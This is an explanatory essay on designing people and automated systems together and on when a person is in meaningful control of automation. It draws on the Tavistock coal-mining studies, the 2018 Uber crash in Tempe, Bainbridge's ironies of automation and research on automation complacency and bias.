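# Keeping People in Control of Automated Systems: Designing the Human and the Machine Together

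## What does it mean to design a person and a machine as one system?

Human-machine system design is the branch of engineering and ergonomics (the study of people at work) that deals with people and automated equipment doing a job together. *Automation* is any technology that, once started, does by itself a task that people did before or could do. For example, an autopilot holds a course, and a program in a benefits office scores claims for risk of fraud. The *operator* is the person who works with an automated system and is expected to direct, check or overrule it. Pilots and control-room technicians are operators. So are nurses who use bedside monitors and caseworkers who use risk scores, though they wouldn't call themselves operators. Some automation acts on the world directly, while a *decision-support tool* only recommends, scores or predicts, and formally leaves the decision to a person.

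Engineers describe control as a loop. In a *control loop*, something measures the state of a process, compares it with the desired state, acts to reduce the difference, and measures again. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room. A person may read the measurements, set the target, make the corrections, or watch the equipment do all of this and step in when it goes wrong. A *human-machine system* consists of the people and equipment that together run the loop.

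Designing a person and a machine as one system means deciding the person's task, information and powers while the machine is still being designed, rather than building the machine first and finding someone to watch it afterwards. It also means judging the result by what the person and machine achieve together. The idea comes from British coal mining in the years after the Second World War.

### What mechanisation did to the miners

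In 1949 the newly nationalised coal industry was in trouble. Productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence averaged 20 per cent, according to *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981), a first-hand history of the research that followed. Eric Trist worked at the Tavistock Institute in London, which studied group relations in industry, and his colleague Ken Bamforth had been a miner. *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) examined how the new machinery had affected the groups of miners who worked the coal.

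Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team worked a short stretch of coal and did every task itself. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast guide to the 1951 paper, recounts how the mechanised longwall spread the men along a far longer face and over three shifts, so that no team could see the whole job. Efficiency rose, but morale fell, and the men fought and blamed one another. Managers could not see the whole operation either, and the mines added layers of supervision. Each man now had one task, and Trist describes the supervision that tied the tasks together as coercive.

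The machinery did not require this arrangement. At the Yorkshire colliery where Bamforth used to work, men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, had organised themselves into groups that swapped roles and shifts and needed very little supervision. Output there was high, absence low and accidents rare. The regional coal board refused to let the research continue and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper, for fear that other miners would expect the same.

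Trist concluded from these cases that a workplace has a technical side and a social side, and that its results depend on how well the two fit. He first spoke of a "best match". The better-known name, *joint optimisation*, came in the 1960s, when his colleague Fred Emery reworked the idea during a project on industrial democracy in Norway. Recent writers, including Xu and Gao (2024) in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, often date the principle to the 1951 paper, but Trist himself dated it a decade or more later. Emery reasoned that work needs both machines, which obey the laws of natural science, and people, who have purposes, and that perfecting one side alone makes the whole worse.

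A little notation, which is not Emery's, makes the claim exact. Let P(t, s) be the performance of a workplace with technical design t and social arrangement s. The usual procedure picks the machine t* that does best under some assumed arrangement, and afterwards looks for the staffing and rules that suit t* best. The result can never beat a search over both at once:

max over s of P(t*, s) ≤ max over t and s of P(t, s)

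That follows from arithmetic alone. Emery made the stronger claim that the left side does fall short. We need evidence to determine whether it does, and by how much.

Some of the best early evidence came from the Durham coalfield. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall units in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. In the first unit, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. In the second, 41 men worked as a single team, shared one pay packet equally and rotated through the tasks and shifts. The first unit lost 20.0 per cent of possible shifts to absence, compared with 8.2 per cent in the second. Output was 67 per cent of the face's estimated potential in the first unit and 95 per cent in the second. Men in the 14 groups spent about a third of their time on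 work outside the production cycle, most of it created by another group, such as clearing coal that the fillers had left for the next shift.

The comparison covers only two units, the men were not randomly assigned to them, and the 67 per cent figure is not adjusted for the poorer haulage at the first pit. Pay and work organisation also changed together, so the figures cannot separate their effects. Trist's later summary of the Durham work gives a smaller gain in output of 25 per cent. Even so, these figures make it hard to believe that the cutting machinery alone determined how well the mine ran.

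The two ways of organizing the work used the same equipment and faced the same disturbance, but they gave different people the power to respond. When the shared team fell behind, it sped up, or did the most urgent jobs first and left the rest for later. The 14 groups could not do this because each had authority over only one task, and only management could correct a delay.

Around 1960 the Tavistock researchers turned to chemical plants and power stations, where they found operators in the modern sense, workers who stood outside the process and adjusted, interpreted and monitored it. The term *sociotechnical system* now applies well beyond factories, to people, their practices and rules, and the artifacts they use, analysed as one working whole. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) divides such a system into technologies, human agents and institutions,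 meaning social rules, whether statutes or habits.

### The pair as the unit

Trist's unit of analysis was the work group. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who helped to found cognitive systems engineering in the 1980s, applied a similar idea to mental work. They treated a person and a machine as a *joint cognitive system*, a single unit that perceives, decides and acts, and judged it by how well it performed.

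An engineer evaluating cruise control on its own would measure how closely it holds the set speed, but one evaluating the driver and car together would measure whether the car keeps a safe distance in traffic, rain and fog. The device may hold its speed perfectly while the driver and car together perform badly, for example because the driver has not noticed that cruise control is still on. Improving one part may also do nothing for the combined system. A very accurate warning doesn't help if it comes too late for the operator to act on it.

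Treating the operator and the equipment as one system also changes how people investigate failures. When an accident happens even though the equipment met its specification, investigators have to ask what the equipment showed the operator, when it showed it, and what she could have done in response. If they treated the two separately, the accident would look like human error.

The system may need to include more than one person and one machine. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (Naikar and colleagues, 2023) criticises the standard models of automation for assuming that one human and one machine work on one narrow task. Fighting a wildfire, by contrast, involves several scattered teams and a network of equipment. Field studies of hospitals, emergency services and military operations show that people move in and out of one another's roles as conditions change. The paper counts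 the joint cognitive system among the ideas that can account for this, along with theories of distributed and self-organising work, and proposes cognitive work analysis as a design method that could combine them.

### Artificial agents and the people around them

Software bots, drones and self-driving cars led some philosophers to fear that no one could fairly be held accountable for what programs do once they learn in use. In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, a commentary in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Johnson and Noorman (2014) instead think that if nobody is accountable for such a system, it will be because people chose to release it without knowing how it would behave and without arranging for anyone to answer for it.

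Johnson and Noorman first recommend understanding artificial agents as "artifacts and social practices organized to accomplish specified tasks through their interactions". Their example in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine is a robot that navigates a hospital on its own to deliver telemedicine. Its developers must make sure that it meets its specifications and endangers no one, and its operators must use it as intended. Johnson and Noorman also give responsibilities to others. Engineers must ensure adequate testing, the hospital must train the staff who run and maintain the robot, and the representatives who buy it for the hospital must check that it will not conflict with existing procedures.

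Suppose the robot halts in a corridor that the resuscitation team needs. Anyone who looks only at the robot will find a navigation fault, or perhaps no fault. Looking at the purchase as well may reveal that nobody asked which corridors had to stay clear. The recommendation exists because a description that leaves people out hides their part in the outcome, which makes it easy to think that no one was responsible.

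The word "autonomous" can obscure people's role in the same way. A drone may be called autonomous because it takes off, lands and flies between waypoints unaided in normal conditions. But Johnson and Noorman point out that its operator may still have to monitor it in irregular conditions, and to do that she needs to understand its status at every moment.

No experiment supports this argument. Listing more contributors also does not establish who is accountable for what, and each person listed can blame the next. The commentary recommends assigning responsibilities explicitly and early, because finished design decisions can rule some assignments out. Whether an assignment gives anyone real power over the system is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as meaningful human control.

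### One alert, two wards

A test of the software alone would miss the differences between two hypothetical hospital wards that install the same program. The program reads patients' vital signs and raises an alert when it predicts that someone is about to deteriorate. In Ward A, each nurse has four patients and may call the emergency team herself. In Ward B, each nurse has ten patients and must page a doctor, who covers three wards and is the only person allowed to order treatment.

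The vendor tests the program on stored patient records and finds that it raises an alert for 80 of every 100 patients who deteriorate. If the two wards have similar patients, this figure applies to both. But a patient benefits only if the program raises the alert, a nurse reads it in time, and someone with the authority to act then does so in time. Suppose nurses in Ward A read 90 per cent of these alerts in time, and timely treatment follows in 90 per cent of those cases. Then 80 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 of every 100 deteriorating patients, get help in time. If the shares in Ward B are 60 and 50 per cent, 24 of every 100 do.

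The test measured the first factor, which is the same in both wards. The wards differ only in the other two factors. A larger test set would not capture those differences, because stored records of vital signs don't include a nurse's workload or whether she is permitted to make a call.

The same calculations can guide design. A better program that catches 90 patients instead of 80 would raise Ward B's number from 24 to 27. If the hospital instead let Ward B's nurses call the emergency team, and treatment then followed as reliably as in Ward A, the number would rise to 43. The hospital could also make the program less sensitive, so that it catches only 75 patients but raises far fewer false alarms. If Ward B's nurses then managed to read 75 per cent of the true alerts in time, the number would be 28, which is higher than with the improved program, even though this setting would look worse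 in the vendor's test. Ward A would do worse with the change, because its nurses were already reading nearly every alert. The best setting of the software therefore depends on the ward, which makes this a small example of joint optimisation.

The Durham faces are a real parallel, with cutting machinery in place of the alert. Kudina and van de Poel make the same point about fairness, using the example of a program that flags possible welfare fraud. Even if the program satisfies a fairness metric, how fairly the agency treats people also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the program's advice and whether citizens can object and appeal.

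### Where the system ends

Critics can reply that a system this wide has no boundary. If the self-driving car includes the roads, the petrol pumps, the traffic laws and the habits of other drivers, then it includes most of society, and a designer who has to consider everything has no idea where to start. This is a strong objection. Kudina and van de Poel note that one can define a banking system at the level of the world, a country, a bank or a single branch. They also note that some sociotechnical systems are too complex to design, so people can only design interventions in them.

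A factor belongs inside the system if it affects the task and the organisation designing the system can act on it. Trist worked mainly with what he called the primary work system, a bounded part of an organisation, such as a department, with the people and equipment that serve one recognised purpose. For the wards, the task is to get timely treatment to a patient who is deteriorating. The nurse's workload and the rule about who may call the emergency team both affect that task, and the hospital can change them, so they belong inside the design. National law on who may prescribe drugs also affects the task, but the hospital cannot change it and has to design around it. The colour of the uniforms does not affect the task, so it is left out. A health ministry designing for the same task would include the prescribing law, because it can act on the law.

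A boundary drawn this way can still be too narrow. In the 1970s an American coal mine tried self-managing teams in one section, and Trist reports good results for both output and safety. When the mine tried to extend the scheme, miners outside the section resented the privileges of those in it, particularly after some inexperienced recruits had won places at the top rate of pay, and the quarrel split the union. Although the miners outside had no part in the section's task, they were able to stop the scheme from spreading. When designers list the people who can act on a system, they therefore have to include those who can block it.

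## When is a person in control of an automated system?

Permission to call the emergency team helps a nurse, but it does not by itself put her in control. She may not know when to use it, or she may find out too late that the team is needed. The usual term for control that goes beyond having a way to intervene is *meaningful human control*. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons from the campaign group Article 36. Diplomats took it up in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and researchers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and hiring software.

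Tests for whether a person is in control of an automated system differ in what they require. Some apply to the whole system of people and machines, some to its design, and some to the person supervising it. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a good case for comparing these tests, because investigators recorded both what happened in the car and what the company had decided beforehand.

### The crash in Tempe

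On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, and one operator sat behind the wheel. Company rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

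The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's logs and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
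| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and unknown object; at 1.5, plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
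| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was moving across the road. Uber included the silent second deliberately because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car only began to slow.

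Uber had made other decisions that left more to the operator. Its engineers had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In October 2017, the company had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

The operator was streaming a television show. She spent 34 per cent of the trip glancing at her phone, as SiliconANGLE (2019) reported from the NTSB's hearing. Investigators concluded that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg, according to KVIA's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*.

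A rough calculation supports them. At 44.6 mph the car covered about 20 metres a second. The Tempe police calculated that it could brake on that road at 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 22 metres. If the operator took 1.5 seconds to react, the car would travel another 30 metres first. To stop in time, she had to notice Herzberg about 2.6 seconds before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres away.

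### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical test comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is her own and responds to reasons. Someone acting from a phobia causes her own behaviour but cannot adjust it to good reasons, so she does not meet this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to decisions that people carry out through machines.

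Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently, in the right way, if those reasons or facts had been different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures well, but it was relying on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system can therefore perform well on familiar cases and still fail the tracking condition.

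The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive.

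In Tempe, tracking failed if the relevant reason was that a car should not hit a person, wherever they cross. Investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The software could sometimes predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

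The car did respond to a different human reason, though. Uber wanted to avoid needless hard braking, and the one-second delay served that aim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. So we can't judge whether tracking succeeded until someone settles whose reasons count. For cars, they point to the traffic rules that public authorities set and to some unwritten conventions between road users. I find it hard to imagine a version of those that lets a car ignore a person in front of it, so I think it is fair to conclude that tracking failed.

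The tracking condition also applies to the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that designers can improve tracking by removing situations the machine handles badly, for instance by giving automated vehicles separate lanes. The median Herzberg crossed had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, and after the crash the city replaced the path with rocks.

Tracing is harder to judge. The operator could do almost nothing by the last second, but her responsibility may trace back to the start of the trip, when she put the phone by the console, or equally to the people at Uber who chose the silent second and the single operator. Read literally, the condition probably holds, since someone at Uber was surely in a position to understand the risks and to expect blame. The wording therefore looks weak, because such a person could satisfy it without doing anything. But Santoni de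 Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing should ensure there are people able and motivated to prevent harm, and by that standard the condition was not met.

### Checking the design before anyone is hurt

Tracking and tracing give an engineer little to inspect. In *Meaningful human control* (2022), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, therefore derived four properties that a team can look for while it is still building the system.

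Engineers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. An explicit *moral operational design domain* adds the situations in which it ought to work. Uber limited testing in Tempe to mapped roads, a top speed of 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, but it set no limit on driving in the dark. With a moral domain, the company would have had to decide whether a car that handled people outside crosswalks so poorly should be driving there at all.

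People and machines also need compatible representations, meaning that their pictures of the situation and of each other fit together. During the silent second, the software had predicted a collision but gave the operator no sign of it. The software depended on her to step in but did not check whether she was watching. A camera filmed her, but the company began monitoring operators' attention in real time only after the crash.

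The property that bears most directly on the operator is a rule about power, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on shared control of vehicles:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and that authority should not exceed their ability. Uber's operator had ample authority, because she could take control at once by touching the brake, wheel or accelerator, and she was responsible for every emergency. But her ability to control the car was limited because she had to watch it alone for long periods while it mostly drove itself. Such work leads to *automation complacency*, or reduced checking of a machine that is usually right.

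The remaining property is a pair of links between what the machine does and what people decided. The *backward* link lets investigators trace an outcome to the decisions behind it. In Tempe it was strong, because investigators could tell from the detailed logs which design rule applied at each moment. The company's own records had a gap, however. IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber could not show investigators if or when it had checked operators' phone use. The *forward* link requires people to be aware of their moral responsibility when they make a decision. The NTSB's finding that Uber had an inadequate safety culture suggests that this link was weak.

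Uber could have found most of these faults in 2017 by reviewing its own plans. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues claim only that the four properties are necessary, so a system could have them all and still not be fully under meaningful human control.

### The person in the seat

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the supervisor instead. *Human oversight* means monitoring an automated system with the ability to intervene, and they take its main purpose to be reducing risk. An overseer is effective, on their account, if and only if she meets four conditions:

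- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to tell when to act and how.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly. Someone who overrides a university admissions system out of racism may meet the other conditions and fail this one.

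Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. The operator in Tempe had causal power until the last couple of seconds. She could see the road but not the software's errors, and while she looked at her phone she could see neither. Whether she was to blame depends on her self-control and her intentions. If the job was so dull that no normal person could have kept watching, she lacked self-control and was not responsible. If she could have kept watching but preferred the show on her phone, she lacked fitting intentions and was responsible.

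Sterz and colleagues allow either reading of carelessness learned from a reliable machine. The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which favours the first reading. But streaming a show takes a deliberate choice, and she had placed the phone by the console at the start of the trip, so the second reading seems to fit that choice better. Her choice does not clear Uber, because Sterz and colleagues hold that several people can be responsible for the same risk, and the company had the power to change the job and good reason to expect that operators would stop watching.

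### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn while in use create a *responsibility gap*. We hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and influence. The maker of such a machine cannot foresee everything it will do after learning, and its user cannot control what it has learned. For some harms, then, we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

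The car in Tempe discarded tracking histories and delayed braking because people had designed it to, so Tempe was not such a case. Fortune reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that engineers could find and fix the fault.

A responsibility gap can also open when the system doesn't learn. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate what the weapon can do, so nobody both knows its limits and feels responsible for its use. Better training or a clearer division of duties would close this gap, so it is a failure of design.

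Learning machines are a harder case. One reply to Matthias is that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she chose a method she knew to be random. This fits Johnson and Noorman's view that people who release a program without knowing how it will behave have chosen to take the risk. But a coin has two known outcomes, while a learning machine may cause a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. If its makers tested it carefully, limited its use and monitored it after release, it seems unfair to blame them for that harm. So there is a gap in responsibility, but it is much smaller than Matthias's argument suggests, and makers who skip those precautions cannot use it as an excuse.

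The opposite danger is blaming someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its makers.

The aftermath in Tempe partly fits this pattern. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, although the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable while police were still investigating the operator, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Yet she had a working brake and enough time to use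 it, so she was not simply a scapegoat. A clearer case would be an operator who watched the road throughout, expected the car to brake as it usually did, and lost her last chance to act during the second when the car gave no warning.

People seem to notice when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) is a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are the participants' own perceptions, which may not match how responsible they were.

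### Can anyone measure it?

Critics object that all of this is too abstract to use. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews complaints that the concept ignores the conditions in which people operate real systems, has no agreed meaning, and lacks a clear method of application. The tests do rely on vague words such as "sufficient", "relevant" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as deliberate. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard the ranking. This is a good reason to keep the definition vague, but a vague definition does not help an inspector who has to pass or fail a particular machine.

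Researchers on automated driving have come closest to measuring control. Calvert describes a *proximity scale*, which orders people's reasons by how closely they bear on the machine's operation, from a driver's immediate reasons to the values of society. In 2024 he and his colleagues used a related model to estimate how far each person involved with an automated vehicle could exert meaningful control, and to produce a score. His 2025 framework extends the approach beyond vehicles by dividing a system into parts and mapping the people and organisations closely or distantly connected with each. Calvert criticises an earlier weapons framework for considering only the operator. For the Tempe crash, such a map would run from the operator through Uber's engineers and managers to the state of Arizona, whose weak oversight of testing the NTSB also listed as a contributing factor.

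A score like this could help a company compare two versions of the same car, but it would not settle how much control is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that requires a close study of each setting. The score is also weak evidence until someone shows that people are less able to prevent harm with low-scoring systems. Individual conditions are easier to measure. An inspector in Tempe could have timed the warning, counted the operators, recorded how long they looked away from the road and asked for the records of phone checks without an agreed definition of control.

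*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) applies Sterz's conditions to screen design. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests, with 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants asked for, among other things, a clear account of their duties and more insight into how the AI reached its marks. The researchers turned these requests into twelve considerations for designers. The workshops ended with paper prototypes, so whether such screens help people catch more errors remains to be tested.

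## Why do people stop checking machines that usually work?

The investigators in Tempe thought that the operator's inattention was typical of people who supervise reliable machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why 35 years before the crash, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her paper dealt mainly with industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something abnormal happens. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Engineers automated these plants partly to get rid of human error, but she argued that the plants could end up depending more on their human operators.

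### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to automate as much of the operator's job as possible. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in the plant. They also cannot automate everything, so the operator keeps the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about how to support.

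The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Someone who controls a process by hand knows what it has been doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been watching has no such preparation, so if she must act quickly, she has very little information to go on. She usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal, but she has had less practice.

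People are bad at watching an automated system, even though it sounds easier than taking over from one. In vigilance studies, which test how well people detect rare signals, even highly motivated people could pay attention for no more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large to control.

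Finally, Bainbridge argued that a person who monitors a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task." A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person. The person checking those decisions cannot repeat the computer's reasoning as fast as it works, so she can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if her judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

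This argument is too strong for some jobs. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and the person checking may have information that the computer lacks. For example, a nurse may see that a sensor has slipped off a patient's finger. The argument works best when the operator has the same information as the computer and no more time.

Better technology has not solved the problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review using case studies from three fields, found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

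### Capacity, attention and attitude

Bainbridge's argument covers four difficulties: the operator's ability to follow the machine, their attention, their attitude to the machine, and whether their skills are still current. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others, so it is useful to separate them. Loss of skill is a large subject with its own evidence, but the other three directly affect whether the operator checks the machine at all.

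Sometimes people lack the capacity to check a machine because it is too fast or too complicated to follow. In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell faster than anyone can watch. By the time someone has diagnosed a fault, the computers may have made many more trades, including some that exploit it. Training also can't prepare pilots for many of the failures that remain in modern autopilots, because these happen in rare combinations of circumstances that the designers did not foresee.

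When a job demands little, an operator's attention tends to shrink to match, and the operator will struggle if the workload suddenly jumps from almost nothing to a great deal. This can happen even to an operator who distrusts the machine.

An operator who is alert and able to follow the machine may still see no point in checking it, because it has nearly always been right. This attitude causes automation complacency. Bainbridge said little about attitude, but she observed that operators stop monitoring a system effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time.

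A trading supervisor who starts taking a break every twenty minutes may be more alert after each one, but she still can't follow thousands of trades a second, and the breaks give her no new reason to doubt the software.

### A better tool with a less careful checker

An operator's attitude towards a tool matters for safety. Suppose an office replaces a decision-support tool that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases with one that is wrong in only 2 per cent. The operator caught 80 per cent of the old tool's errors, but she trusts the new tool more and catches only 20 per cent of its errors.

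| Per 1,000 cases (invented numbers) | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the operator catches | 80 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 16 |

The tool makes 80 per cent fewer errors, but the share of cases with an uncaught error falls by only 20 per cent, from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent. If e is the tool's error rate and c is the share of errors that the operator catches, the rate of uncaught errors is e × (1 − c). An office that measures only e will greatly overestimate the improvement.

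A new tool can even increase the number of errors that get through. If it were wrong in 4 per cent of cases and the operator still caught only 20 per cent of its errors, 32 errors in every 1,000 cases would get through, compared with 20 before. She would have to catch at least half of the tool's errors to keep that number at 20 or below.

The operator may also catch fewer errors because improvements to the tool have removed the obvious ones first, leaving those that even a careful person may find hard to spot. Telling her to pay more attention would then do little good.

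Failing to check a machine is most dangerous when the machine is good enough to trust but still fails often enough to do harm. People stay alert when they use a plainly poor tool because they keep seeing it fail. Drivers never check a car's automatic gearbox, but it is so dependable that this hardly matters.

### Constant and variable reliability

The example assumes that people check less when a machine is usually right. The best-known test of this assumption was an experiment at the Catholic University of America, which Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched four gauges and corrected any fault it detected. The researchers told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned that the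 automatic system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. For half of the participants, the automation caught a constant number of them, either 14 (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent) depending on the person. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the automation was off for the last 20 minutes.

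The two groups performed about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed, and their detection rate soon exceeded 80 per cent. The rate stayed low among people with constant automation. They improved once the automation was off and they had to catch every fault themselves, but they never caught up with the other group.

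The researchers explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. People don't settle on a fixed view of a machine whose performance changes.

One result does not fit the usual account of complacency. When the machine's reliability was constant, whether it caught 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of the faults made no significant difference to how well people detected its failures. Detection depended instead on whether reliability changed, at least between those two levels. Later work, including a 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson, suggests that people generally detect more failures when automation is less reliable. But the shape of the relationship is uncertain, and I would not treat the drop from 80 to 20 per cent in the invented example as typical.

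The participants may have been following instructions rather than being complacent, since they had two other jobs to do and the researchers had asked them to concentrate on those. Checking the gauges less often would be sensible if the automation were nearly perfect. But a system that misses seven faults out of sixteen is hardly reliable enough to leave unchecked, and the people using it still missed many of the faults it failed to catch.

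The other tasks seem essential to the effect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. Most operators have other things to do, so the version with several tasks is probably closer to their situation. But heavier workloads don't always make people leave the machine alone. Bainbridge cites a 1972 paper by H. W. Sinaiko in which people let the computer carry most of the responsibility when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

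### Following bad advice

Operators can also check too little when a tool gives them advice. *Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation over other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a nurse ignores a patient's grey face because no alert has sounded. In an error of commission, the operator does something wrong because the tool recommended it, as when a nurse gives a drug that the software suggests although the patient's chart records an allergy to it.

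*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. The review treats complacency and bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays a central role. Someone who trusts a tool's advice looks less carefully at other evidence, so she may never notice when that evidence contradicts the advice.

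Public offices provide examples outside the laboratory. *Automating Inequality* (2017), by Virginia Eubanks, describes child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were tempted to change their own risk estimates to match those of a program that scored hotline calls. Such changes are hard to detect afterwards because the matching estimates in the file look like two independent opinions. In Washington, D.C., a risk assessment system was used for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. People had assumed that someone had rigorously validated it.

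### Taking over when the machine fails

Even an operator who notices a failure immediately may not be ready to deal with it. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening in the process, what it means and what is likely to come next. Bainbridge's manual operators were building it up when they arrived early. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied its loss as part of the "out-of-the-loop" problem, people's difficulty in taking a task back from a machine. Their results suggested that people kept better awareness, and resumed manual work more successfully, when the automation did a medium share of the job than when it did all of it.

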